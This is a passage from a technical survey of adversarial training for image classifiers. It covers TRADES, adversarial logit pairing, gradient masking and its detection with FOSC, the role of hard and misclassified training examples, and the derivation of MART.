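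Liu and Ojha also tried to correct wrong targets directly. DGAD, an earlier method for training a model from a teacher, rearranges the teacher's probabilities when the teacher misclassifies an image, so that the true class has the highest probability. In example A, this would change the target from (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). When Liu and Ojha adjusted their own model's clean or perturbed predictions to make the targets correct, robust accuracy fell. They suspect the altered targets made the model overconfident, but did not establish the cause.

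## How a consistency penalty can hide weaknesses from attacks

A consistency penalty covers only the perturbed copies that the training attack finds. If the attack misses a damaging perturbation, the loss doesn't train the model to resist it. The penalty can also fall because the model's outputs have become less sensitive in general, even though its decisions are still just as easy to change. In both cases, the model is less robust than it appears from training.

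### Smaller changes in the output

The cat picture from earlier, with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), illustrates the second problem. With β = 6, the TRADES loss on this picture is about 1.61, most of it from the penalty. If all the model's logits are divided by ten, the attack still changes the prediction from cat to dog, but all the probabilities are now close to one third, and the KL divergence drops from 0.21 to about 0.002. Cross-entropy on the clean picture rises from 0.36 to 0.99, but the total loss falls to about 1.01. The loss on this one picture therefore falls by more than a third with no gain in robustness.

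Something similar may happen in real training. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training and found that PGD-20 moved its logits less on test images that the model got wrong under attack than on those it still got right. In an ordinarily trained model tested with random noise, the logits moved more on the failures, as one would expect. Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training enforces too much consistency on the failures, so the model fails to use information in the perturbation that could have helped place the decision boundary. They propose an extra penalty that makes the logits change in proportion to the perturbation.

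The measurement does not establish that conclusion. A small change in the logits is enough to push an image close to the decision boundary across it, and a misclassified example is already on the wrong side. Because Wang and Liu sorted images by the final prediction, both kinds would be counted as failures even if training had treated every image alike.

### Loss surfaces that trap the attack

The other problem concerns the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of the image. Suppose an attacker can move an image in only one direction, by up to eight levels. The KL divergence rises from zero to 0.05 at three levels, dips to 0.01 at five, and then climbs to 1.5 at eight. PGD starts next to the clean image and takes steps of two levels. It moves to two and then to four, where the divergence is falling, so it steps back to two. It then alternates between these positions until its steps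 run out. If it ends at four levels, where the divergence is about 0.03, the penalty is 0.18 at β = 6. The perturbation at eight levels would have given a penalty of 9.

An attack with steps of six levels would jump over the dip and reach the limit on its second step. An attack that started from a random position beyond five levels would also reach the limit. But the model will appear robust to a researcher who tests it with the training attack.

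Training can unintentionally produce loss surfaces that hide weaknesses from attacks, because each update lowers the loss at the points the attack reached and may leave it high elsewhere. Qin, Martens and Gowal (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, describe this as a known risk of training against weak attacks that need little compute, and add a penalty that keeps the loss close to linear around each training image. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, repeats a comparison between this problem and reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a system scores well on the quantity it is trained on in a way that defeats the purpose of that quantity.

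### Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

Adversarial logit pairing, which penalises the distance between clean and perturbed logits, is the clearest case. Kannan and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/255, using targeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to make the model predict a particular wrong class. Targeted attacks are common on ImageNet because many of its classes are nearly identical, such as similar breeds of dog, and confusing two of these is hardly a serious failure. The model with logit pairing classified 27.9% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 3.9% for the model they trained adversarially on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. None of the attacks used more than ten steps.

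Engstrom and colleagues tested the model that Kannan's team had released. They first changed only the number of PGD steps in the accompanying evaluation code, from 20 to 100, and accuracy dropped significantly. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it until it stopped making progress, for at most 1,000 steps. This attack made the model predict the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images, and the model classified 0.6% correctly. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

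Plots of the loss around test images suggested why the short attack had failed. The loss surface was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary network's, with a dip close to the clean image, and the attack needed more steps to get through it. At the full budget the two networks were about equally defenceless, so the penalty had only slowed the attack.

Engstrom and colleagues also objected to the way the model was trained. Its label loss used clean images, whereas plain adversarial training uses perturbed ones. It was also trained against a targeted attack, which is easier to resist than an attack that can aim for any wrong class. Kannan's team accepted the result for the released model but replied that the published figures came from other, unreleased models. The re-test therefore refutes the claim that the released model is robust, but it does not show how much logit pairing adds to proper adversarial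 training.

### Logit penalties under a wider search

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained models with and without logit pairing on three datasets. They tried many combinations of step size and number of steps for PGD, then restarted the best attack from many random positions. They counted an image as robust only if every restart failed.

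They also tested two methods from Kannan and colleagues that need less computation and involve no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Kannan and colleagues were surprised by how well clean logit pairing resisted attacks, and suspected it worked by making the logits smaller.

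The table gives robust accuracy for the default PGD settings and for the strongest attack. The budget was 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, twice the usual size. "Mixed" means the label loss used clean and perturbed images in equal parts.

| Training | MNIST, default | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
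| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, label loss on clean images | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Mixed adversarial training | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| The same with logit pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Plain adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| The same with logit pairing | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing has the highest robust accuracy under the default attack, but its accuracy falls to 1.7% under the strongest attack. On MNIST, the strongest attack used 10,000 restarts, and for some images only a few of the starting positions led to an adversarial example.

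The evidence against adversarial logit pairing is weaker. When added to mixed training, it still helped under the strongest attack, by 1.7 points on MNIST and 3.2 on CIFAR-10. When added to plain adversarial training, it appeared to help under the default attack on both datasets, but models trained without it did better under the strongest attack. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so the 0.3-point gap on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack amounts to three images and means little, but the three-point advantage seen under the default attack disappeared.

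On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, Mosbach and colleagues tested another model released by Kannan's team. Its accuracy under targeted attack was 31.8% with ten steps, 10.0% with 400 larger steps and 3.6% with 100 restarts. The best models in this experiment were adversarially trained on perturbed images alone. Their accuracy under attack was 16.3% without logit pairing and 16.5% with it, but pairing lowered accuracy on clean images from 41.2% to 37.0%.

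An attack that uses only the model's outputs, and no gradients, can reveal a weakness but greatly understate it. On MNIST, such an attack reduced the accuracy of logit squeezing to 54.1%, compared with 70.6% under default PGD. Athalye and colleagues list a gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient-based one as a sign of gradient masking. But the final accuracy was far lower, at 5.0%.

### TRADES runs that differ only in the random seed

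These failures involved short attacks or, in some cases, no adversarial training. TRADES trains against a ten-step attack and had remained robust to longer ones, so the results of Li and colleagues were more surprising. They trained TRADES repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the images. Two of their CIFAR-100 runs gave the following results.

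| Run | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | 24.4% | 20.3% | 4.1 points |
| Second seed | 28.7% | 10.4% | 18.3 points |

The first gap is normal. The second run looks better under PGD but is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. Anyone who picks the best seed, setting or checkpoint by PGD accuracy, as is common, would choose the second model. Early stopping, the usual protection against robust overfitting, doesn't help because it also uses PGD accuracy to choose a checkpoint.

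Li and colleagues then counted how many of ten runs became unstable, meaning that PGD greatly overestimated their robustness. On CIFAR-100, with a learning rate of 0.1 and β = 3, all ten runs were unstable at a batch size of 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. Zero out of ten is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be up to about a quarter. Larger learning rates and smaller values of β made instability more likely, and it was rare at β = 6, the usual setting. The number of classes also mattered, with instability less common on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100.

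Gradient masking becomes less common as β, the weight on the consistency penalty, increases. If masking arose only because it lowers the penalty, a larger β should make it more common, so this is evidently only part of the explanation. Batch size and learning rate also affect masking, so the way the optimiser moves through the weights must matter too.

Conflict between the gradients of the two terms, discussed in the previous section, is one possible cause of the instability in TRADES. But when Waseda and colleagues varied the batch size for a simple feature penalty on CIFAR-10, about half of the parameters had conflicting gradients at every size, and the share seemed to grow with larger batches. By contrast, the instability in TRADES fell with larger batches. The two losses differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it does not support the idea that gradient conflict causes the instability.

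The finding that β = 6 is mostly safe is good news for the literature on TRADES. Zhang and colleagues used this value for their main result, and recent work still uses it. For example, Teymourian and colleagues set β = 6 for TRADES in all their experiments. Studies that vary β are at greater risk of misleading results, especially on datasets with many classes, because PGD is most likely to overestimate the robustness of their low-β models.

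### Measuring whether the attack has converged

AutoAttack reveals an unstable run but is too slow to use throughout training, so Li and colleagues monitored two quantities that are faster to compute. Both are calculated from gradients that the training attack needs anyway.

The first is the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced to measure how well the training attack has solved its maximisation problem. For a perturbed image x′ it is

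FOSC = ε ‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩

where g is the gradient of the attack's loss at x′, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the last term multiplies each channel's change by its gradient and adds up the results. If the loss were a straight slope, the first term would be the largest increase available within the budget and the second the increase that the current perturbation achieves. FOSC is zero when the attack has pushed every channel to its limit in the direction of the gradient, and it grows when the gradient still points somewhere the attack has not gone.

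In the one-direction example, the attack is stuck at four levels, where the slope is about −0.02 per level. FOSC is 8 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.24 there, and zero at eight levels, where the slope points outward. A high value after the last step therefore means that the attack has not settled. A low value doesn't show that the attack has found the highest loss, because FOSC is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, including on a flat surface or at the top of a minor bump. FOSC can detect a rough surface that keeps the attack moving about, but it would miss masking caused by vanishing gradients.

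The second quantity is the cosine similarity between the gradients at different steps of the attack, a measure from Lee, Bae and Yoon's *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*. On a smooth surface, successive gradients point in much the same direction, so the similarity is close to 1. In the example, the slope is positive at two levels and negative at four, so the similarity between successive steps is −1.

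In the unstable runs, FOSC was high and the gradients were less similar from step to step, so Li and colleagues identified gradient masking as the cause. They also observed sudden spikes in the gradient of the KL term. Such spikes are consistent with a surface on which a small movement changes the penalty a lot.

Gomes had earlier tested related measures on a wider range of defences. One measure, the cosine similarity between the perturbations from a one-step attack and from PGD, was 0.72 for plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.07 for a model whose one-step adversarial training had collapsed. Nine published defences, including MART, scored between 0.65 and 0.77. Two others, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, scored 0.48 and 0.45. Their accuracy also fell the most between PGD and AutoAttack, from 67.5% and 73.5% respectively to 39.0% for both. Gomes argues that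 gradient masking comes in degrees and that such measures can rank models by it. The scores also depend on the architecture, so a new network's scores need to be compared with those of a trusted robust model of the same design.

### Recovery and remedies

Some unstable runs recovered without intervention. Li and colleagues call this self-healing, meaning that the model returns during training to a state in which PGD no longer overestimates its robustness. Because masking can come and go within a run, an AutoAttack result for the last checkpoint does not establish the robustness of an earlier one.

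Self-healing also suggested a remedy. The trainer checks FOSC at intervals and, when it exceeds a threshold, adds Gaussian noise to the input images. The noise moves the images away from the exact points around which the uneven surface has formed, which plausibly forces the model to smooth that surface. Based on their experiments, Li and colleagues recommend this method as an alternative to choosing safer settings or retraining with a new seed. Its advantage over retraining is that it acts during the original run.

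Two further experiments suggest that the KL attack causes the problem. The problem disappeared when Li and colleagues changed the training attack to maximise cross-entropy with the true label but kept the KL penalty in the loss. It remained when they added adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the model to withstand small changes to its weights as well as its inputs. The KL attack may get stuck more easily because it depends on a little random noise for its first step, whereas cross-entropy usually has a useful gradient from the start. The experiments don't test that explanation directly.

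TRADES can also be the more stable method. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) gave training images completely random labels and found that plain adversarial training could fail to converge, with unstable gradients, while TRADES still fitted the labels. In that experiment, stability means that the training loss goes down. Li and colleagues' unstable runs also appeared to train successfully, which makes them hard to spot.

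Later work has used the finding more than it has tested it. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites it as evidence that the safety of TRADES depends on its settings, and builds FOSC into a testing toolkit as a quick check before attacks that need more computation. Talluri reports that the toolkit's preliminary check was right about gradient masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged on CIFAR-10. That figure leaves out any masked models that the check failed to flag. The result also does not replicate the TRADES experiments, so the counts of unstable runs still rest on Li and colleagues' ten seeds per setting.

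## Which training examples decide the final robustness

TRADES gives its consistency term the same weight on every training image. Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment to test whether images that the model misclassifies before any attack matter as much for robustness as those it classifies correctly. The result led them to develop MART, and much of the later work on misclassified examples responds to that method.

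### The experiment by Wang and colleagues

The researchers used the eight-layer network mentioned earlier, trained with ten-step PGD, to choose two groups of CIFAR-10 training images. One group held the 13% that the network misclassified, and the other was an equally large set that it classified correctly. They then retrained the network several times, each time treating one group differently and all other images as usual, and measured robust accuracy on the test set with PGD-20.

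| Change to the group | Result for misclassified examples | Result for correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | Robust accuracy drops sharply | Robust accuracy drops slightly |
| One-step attack instead of ten-step PGD | Almost no effect | Robust accuracy tends to fall |
| KL penalty added to the usual loss | Robust accuracy rises significantly | Robust accuracy rises less |

Earlier work had found that removing a small share of the training images does not reduce robustness. Wang and colleagues conclude from the first comparison that this holds for correctly classified examples but not for misclassified ones. However, they kept clean versions of the images in training, and the network may have learned to fit their labels using details that an attacker can easily erase. The sharp drop in robustness could mean that perturbed copies of misclassified examples build robustness, or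 that clean copies damage it. Retraining without the misclassified examples would have separated these explanations.

The second comparison may have a simple explanation. Cross-entropy pushes up the true class's logit with a gradient of magnitude 1 − q_y, where q_y is the model's probability for that class. If a weak attack leaves a misclassified image with q_y = 0.05 and a strong one leaves it with 0.01, the magnitude is 0.95 or 0.99, so the choice of attack hardly matters. On a correctly classified image, a weak attack might leave q_y at 0.7 and a strong one at 0.4, so the stronger attack doubles the magnitude from 0.3 to 0.6.

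In the third comparison, the KL penalty came on top of cross-entropy on the perturbed copy, so the loss for the group was CE(q, y) + β KL(p||q). If p stays fixed, this loss is lowest when

q = (y + βp) / (1 + β)

where y stands for the label written as probabilities, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The two terms therefore act like a single cross-entropy with a softer target. For the misclassified example A from the section on TRADES, with p = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), a β of 6 gives a target of about (0.31, 0.60, 0.09). For the correct example B, with p = (0.9, 0.07, 0.03), the target is about (0.91, 0.06, 0.03). The penalty hardly changes the goal for B, but for A it removes most of the pressure to give the perturbed copy its true label.

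*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about hard images in general. The model usually misclassifies both the clean image and its perturbed copy, so the clean prediction is an easier target than the label. The gain that Wang and colleagues saw may therefore have come from giving the misclassified examples an easier target.

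The experiment used one small network and one dataset, and the results are training curves under PGD-20 only. The lack of a stronger attack matters most for the third comparison, since a KL penalty can make a model look more robust under PGD than it is. The misclassified group contains many of the hardest training images, while the correct group probably includes many easy ones. The experiment therefore can't show whether misclassification itself matters or whether images the network only just gets right would have behaved the same way.

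### A similar test with one-step attacks

*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* nearly repeats the first comparison, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a one-step training attack. When the attack perturbed only the correctly classified examples and left the misclassified ones clean, training was more stable, but robust accuracy was lower than when it perturbed all examples. This agrees with Wang and colleagues.

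Another experiment in the paper did the reverse, perturbing only the misclassified examples. Robust accuracy was much lower and training was less stable, which the paper presents as evidence that these perturbed copies do harm. But this run left most of the training set unperturbed, so its low robustness is weak evidence about the effect of misclassified examples.

Its division of training images into the five groups mentioned earlier is more informative. In one run, robustness to PGD collapsed around epoch 91, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. The one-step attack suddenly stopped fooling the network on most correct examples. On most misclassified examples, it changed the wrong prediction to the right one, which the paper calls label flipping. A one-step attack therefore isn't necessarily safe for the whole training set, even if it may be adequate for 13% of the images while PGD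 perturbs the rest, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

### Why a network misclassifies training images

A large network with ordinary training fits nearly every training image. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, a ResNet-50 misclassified 0.02% of its clean training images after ordinary training, compared with 2.8% after adversarial training at a small perturbation budget and 14% at a budget four times as large. Adversarial training therefore caused most of these misclassifications.

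The number of misclassified examples also depends on the network and on when training stops. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 with PGD on CIFAR-100 until it classified over 99% of the clean training images correctly. At that point, too few images would be misclassified to form a fixed group like the 13% in the first experiment.

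The relative difficulty of images changes much less. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained two networks from different random seeds and used each to rank all the training images by their loss under attack. The two rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, which means they put about 92% of image pairs in the same order.

An image may be hard because it lies near the boundary between two classes, because it is atypical of its class, or because its label is wrong. Researchers often identify atypical images with a memorisation score:

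mem(x) = P(correct on x after training with x) − P(correct on x after training without x)

If 95% of networks label an image correctly when it is in their training set and only 15% do so when it is missing, its memorisation score is 0.80. Networks evidently learn little about this image from the other training images, so they have to memorise its label. *How benign is benign overfitting?* found that training images that an adversarially trained network misclassified, but an ordinary one got right, had higher scores than other images of their class.

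A photograph of an unusual cat and a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" can both score highly, so a high score does not show whether the label is correct. Only the first photograph will help the network to recognise other cats. *APEX* (2026) cites evidence that networks learn these two kinds of image differently, and notes that confusing them makes it harder to interpret how memorisation affects robustness.

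### Mislabelled images

The case against memorising wrong labels is the easiest to make. Suppose a cluster of images all belong to the same class and lie within a small distance ρ of a central image. If one of them has the wrong label and the network fits it, every other image in the cluster is within 2ρ of a misclassified image, so an attacker who can change an image by up to 2ρ can make the network misclassify any of them.

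*How benign is benign overfitting?* turns this into a theorem for any classifier with no training errors. If 100 equally common clusters cover all the data and 1% of labels are flipped at random, about 76,000 training images are enough for a 95% chance that every cluster contains a mislabelled image. Adversarial error is then 100%, even if the classifier makes no other mistakes. Real photographs are unlikely to fall into so few tight clusters, and the paper acknowledges that networks are far more vulnerable than memorised label noise alone would explain. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves a related result, that fitting noise greatly increases adversarial risk even though the true model is robust.

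The first paper also gave random labels to 15% of the images in MNIST. An ordinary network fitted every label, but an adversarially trained one ended up misclassifying 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. By then, almost all the extra weight given to misclassified examples would have gone to the randomly labelled images.

The paper presents the result as evidence that adversarial training ignores some label noise. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 9,000 had random labels, and around 900 of those would have been correct by chance. The adversarially trained network must still have fitted roughly 7,000 wrong labels. It resisted memorisation better than the ordinary network, but not by much.

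### Atypical images with correct labels

Wrong labels probably account for only a small part of the problem on standard datasets. Xu and colleagues describe CIFAR-100 as having very few mislabelled images, yet about 40% of its training images have a memorisation score above 0.15, their threshold for an atypical image. They call a test image atypical if classifying it correctly depends strongly on one of these training images.

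As PGD training went on, Xu and colleagues' networks came to fit almost all the atypical training images, and clean accuracy on the atypical test images rose to about 40%. Robust accuracy on those test images stayed at about 10% throughout. Xu and colleagues suggest that each rare kind of image has too few examples for robustness to carry over to new ones, since robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning.

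Fitting the atypical images also reduced accuracy on typical ones. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 finished training with 92% clean accuracy and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images when the training set contained no atypical images, but 85% and 44% when it contained all of them. Ordinary training did not show this drop. One of the harmful images is a plate that looks very much like an apple, and a network that learns to call it a plate may then have trouble recognising actual apples.

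Xu and colleagues support this explanation with measurements of the networks' internal features. The average "cosine distance" between typical images of different classes fell from 0.66 to 0.59 as they added atypical images, which they interpret as the classes becoming more mixed. But their formula is for cosine similarity, and a fall in similarity would mean the classes became more separate, so this part of the evidence is doubtful.

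The next table shows their CIFAR-100 results for several training methods with ResNet-18. Robust accuracy is under PGD.

| Training | Typical: clean | Typical: robust | Atypical: clean | Atypical: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, checkpoint with best robust accuracy | 90.6% | 59.0% | 29.5% | 7.7% |
| PGD, checkpoint with best clean accuracy | 88.3% | 51.0% | 40.1% | 8.3% |
| TRADES | 88.9% | 57.1% | 37.3% | 10.9% |
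| MART | 85.3% | 62.2% | 25.3% | 10.1% |

Between the two PGD checkpoints, the network gained 10.6 points of clean accuracy on atypical images and lost 8 points of robust accuracy on typical ones. MART has the highest robust accuracy on typical images and the lowest clean accuracy on both kinds. It gives misclassified examples a larger consistency penalty, but its robust accuracy exceeds that of the first PGD checkpoint by slightly more on typical images (3.2 points) than on atypical ones (2.4).

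*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes had far fewer images than others. At a small perturbation budget of 2/255, adversarial training improved robust accuracy overall, but on the rarest class the adversarially trained network was less robust than an ordinary one.

### Memorising labels under attack

TRADES, unlike PGD training, can fit completely random labels. Dong and colleagues saw it reach nearly 100% accuracy on both clean and perturbed CIFAR-10 training images with such labels. They found no architecture, optimiser or number of attack steps that let PGD training fit random labels.

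TRADES fitted the random labels when PGD training did not because it learns the clean images first. Its cross-entropy term uses clean images, and during the first 25 epochs clean accuracy rose while robust accuracy did not. The KL term became important only later, when the network had memorised many of the clean images, and it then extended the memorised labels to the perturbed copies. PGD training has to fit the perturbed copies from the start. Those copies change whenever the network's weights change, so the gradient can jump even after a tiny update. When Dong and colleagues started PGD training with clean images and gradually shifted the loss towards perturbed ones, it also fitted the random labels.

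When an image is mislabelled, a consistency term at first pulls the prediction on the perturbed copy towards the model's prediction on the clean image, which may be better than the label. Once the network has memorised the wrong label for the clean image, the same term makes it give that label to the perturbed copy as well.

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to memorisation, mainly of labels that are overconfident rather than wrong. Some correctly labelled images lie so close to another class that a network should not be certain about every perturbed copy, but the usual training target assigns all the probability to one class. Consistent with this explanation, robust overfitting disappeared when the perturbation budget was small, which keeps perturbed copies closer to the original.

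### Removing the hardest images

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, provide the comparison missing from the original experiment. They ranked CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network got them wrong during training. When they removed the 10,000 hardest images, the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 rose from 51.80% to 53.36%, but its clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

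Replacing the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones lowered clean accuracy, but robust accuracy stayed close to that of normal training. These images therefore probably contributed little to robustness.

In another test, Lee and colleagues trained one network with the 5,000 hardest images and another without them. Under attack, the first classified up to 100% of those images correctly and the second 0%. They take this as proof of memorisation, but the result is less convincing than it looks because they had selected images that networks kept getting wrong. The network trained without them was therefore likely to score very low anyway.

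The choice of attack affects the results. In further experiments, Lee and colleagues trained on all images for 90 epochs and then continued without the hardest 10%. They tested the networks with PGD and adaptive auto attack, a stronger attack that adjusts its starting points to the model. Each cell gives robust accuracy first with all images, then with the hardest removed.

| Dataset | PGD | Adaptive auto attack |
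|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.44% → 56.18% | 51.80% → 52.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.82% → 31.64% | 27.36% → 28.05% |
| SVHN | 52.88% → 55.52% | 35.20% → 40.87% |
| STL-10 | 36.49% → 35.27% | 33.12% → 33.15% |

On three of the four datasets, removing the images appeared to hurt robustness slightly under PGD but helped, or at least did no harm, under the stronger attack. Dong and colleagues had a similar result with co-teaching, in which two networks select training images for each other to filter out those with unreliable labels. At the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10, co-teaching lowered robust accuracy from 52.64% to 51.27% under ten-step PGD but raised it from 47.74% to 49.60% under AutoAttack. The differences are small, but they are a reason to be cautious about any conclusion about hard examples that rests on PGD alone, including that of Wang and colleagues.

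Removing hard images helped most when Lee and colleagues removed about 20% of the images, and it helped less as the perturbation budget became smaller. At a budget of 2/255, removing the hardest 10% lowered robust accuracy from 83.04% to 82.70%. Their theoretical argument that hard examples always reduce robustness assumes that these images contain no features that survive an attack, so it can't show whether this is true of real images.

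### Early and late in training

Liu and colleagues ranked images by their average loss under attack across all epochs, then trained a ResNet-18 on the 10,000 easiest, the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 chosen at random. The network trained on the easiest images showed no robust overfitting, while PGD training on the hardest images failed. An upper bound on how fast the network's output can change with its input was 39 times as large for the hardest images as for the easiest. But when Liu and colleagues started with the easiest images and gradually added harder ones, the added images improved robustness, provided that training stopped early.

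Timing may explain much of the disagreement. In normal training on all of CIFAR-10, the loss on the easiest images fell first. The loss on the hardest images fell fastest late in training, while robust accuracy on the test set was getting worse. Most of the gains that Lee and colleagues report also come from changes made after epoch 90, when the network had already seen the hard images many times. Hard images could help early on, while the network learns features they share with other images, and do harm later, when the network can reduce the loss only by memorising them.

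*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) seriously challenges the idea that hard images cause robust overfitting. Removing images with a large loss during training left robust overfitting basically unchanged, while removing those with a small loss eliminated it. These findings could still be compatible with the earlier results, because an image that was hard for most of training has a small loss once the network has memorised it. Removing small-loss images late in training would then also remove many newly memorised ones. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

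### Changing the weights for easy and hard images

Removing an image removes both its cross-entropy loss and its consistency penalty. Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, changed the two separately in TRADES. For every training image, they kept a running average of q_y, the probability of the true class on the perturbed copy. They call the 30% of images with the lowest averages, in effect the hardest, "accuracy-crucial", and the 30% with the highest, in effect the easiest, "robustness-crucial". After epoch 50, they changed either the cross-entropy weight (normally 1) or the consistency weight (normally 6) for one group and kept everything else the same.

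| Change | Hardest 30% | Easiest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy weight raised to 1.5 | Clean accuracy rises, but robust overfitting becomes severe | Little effect |
| Cross-entropy weight lowered to 0.5 | Robust overfitting eases, but clean accuracy falls a lot | Little effect |
| Consistency weight raised | Smaller robust gain for more loss of clean accuracy (β = 8) | Larger robust gain for less loss of clean accuracy (β = 18) |
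| Consistency weight lowered | Larger clean gain for less loss of robustness (β = 4) | Smaller clean gain for more loss of robustness (β = 1) |

Cross-entropy on the clean hard images caused the severe overfitting in the first row. This fits the suggestion that the network in the original experiment lost robustness because it trained on clean copies of misclassified examples. The consistency results favour a smaller penalty on hard images and a larger one on easy images, the reverse of MART's weighting.

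Ge and colleagues found that raising the weight by 2 on the hardest group of images had an effect roughly comparable in size to raising it by 12 on the easiest. This supports Wang and colleagues' finding that the treatment of misclassified examples has a larger effect than the treatment of correctly classified ones. But a larger effect is not necessarily better, because the extra penalty on hard images reduced clean accuracy more relative to the robustness it gained.

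## MART: a consistency penalty weighted towards misclassified examples

MART, short for Misclassification Aware adveRsarial Training, trains the model to predict the labels of perturbed images, as plain adversarial training does, and adds the KL penalty from TRADES. It multiplies the penalty on each image by 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the true label on the clean image, so the weight is close to 1 when that probability is low. Wang and colleagues based the design on the experiment in the previous section, where a KL penalty raised robust accuracy more on misclassified examples than on correctly classified ones.

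### A separate risk for misclassified examples

The derivation starts from indicators, written 1[...], which equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Let h(x) be the class the model predicts for a clean image x with true label y, and x̂ the perturbed copy that the attack finds. The goal of plain adversarial training is to reduce the label indicator, 1[h(x̂) ≠ y], which is 1 when the model misclassifies the perturbed copy.

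For a misclassified example, Wang and colleagues add a consistency indicator:

R⁻(x) = 1[h(x̂) ≠ y] + 1[h(x̂) ≠ h(x)]

They reason that the label indicator may be too hard to reduce directly on an image that the model misclassifies even without a perturbation. The consistency indicator has a weaker requirement, that the prediction stay the same under attack.

For a correctly classified example, h(x) equals y, so 1[h(x̂) ≠ h(x)] and 1[h(x̂) ≠ y] are the same thing. Adding the consistency indicator would only count the same failure twice, so the risk is simply

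R⁺(x) = 1[h(x̂) ≠ y]

One formula covers both cases if the consistency indicator is multiplied by 1[h(x) ≠ y], which switches it off for correct examples. Training should then minimise

average over (x, y) of { 1[h(x̂) ≠ y] + 1[h(x̂) ≠ h(x)] · 1[h(x) ≠ y] }

### What this risk rewards

The table lists every possible outcome for one image.

| Clean prediction | Prediction on the perturbed copy | Label indicator | Active consistency indicator | Risk |
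|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Same wrong class | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Different wrong class | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0 | 1 | 1 |

While the model misclassifies the clean image, the risk is at least 1. Training can lower it from 2 to 1 by making the model repeat its mistake on the perturbed copy, but the image still counts as an error in both clean and robust accuracy. The risk reaches zero only when the model classifies both versions correctly, which the consistency indicator does not directly encourage.

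The last row is also odd, because a model that gets the clean image wrong and the perturbed copy right has the same risk as one that gives both the same wrong label. A perfect attack would never turn a misclassified image into a correctly classified one, since the attacker is allowed to leave the image unchanged, but PGD occasionally does.

The definition does not determine which perturbation the attack returns for a misclassified example. The clean image already maximises the label indicator, as does every other misclassified image within the budget. If the attack returned the clean image, the consistency indicator would automatically be zero. The size of the consistency risk therefore depends on which of these maximisers the attack returns.

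The penalty could still plausibly help training. If the model gives the same wrong answer everywhere within the budget, a later update that corrects the clean image may also correct its perturbed versions. The update might correct fewer of them if the model gave them several different wrong answers. This is a conjecture about how networks learn and doesn't follow from the risk formula.

### Replacing the indicators

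As in the derivation of TRADES, Wang and colleagues replace each of the three indicators with a smooth quantity.

For the label indicator they use what they call boosted cross-entropy:

BCE(q, y) = −ln q_y − ln(1 − max q_k), with the maximum over the wrong classes k ≠ y

The added part is a margin term that grows as the most likely wrong class gains probability, so the model has to lower that class's probability as well as raise the true class's. Wang and colleagues argue that perturbed images need a stronger classifier because they make the decision boundary more complicated, and they describe the margin term as a simple boost that works well in their experiments. Other boosted losses might work too.

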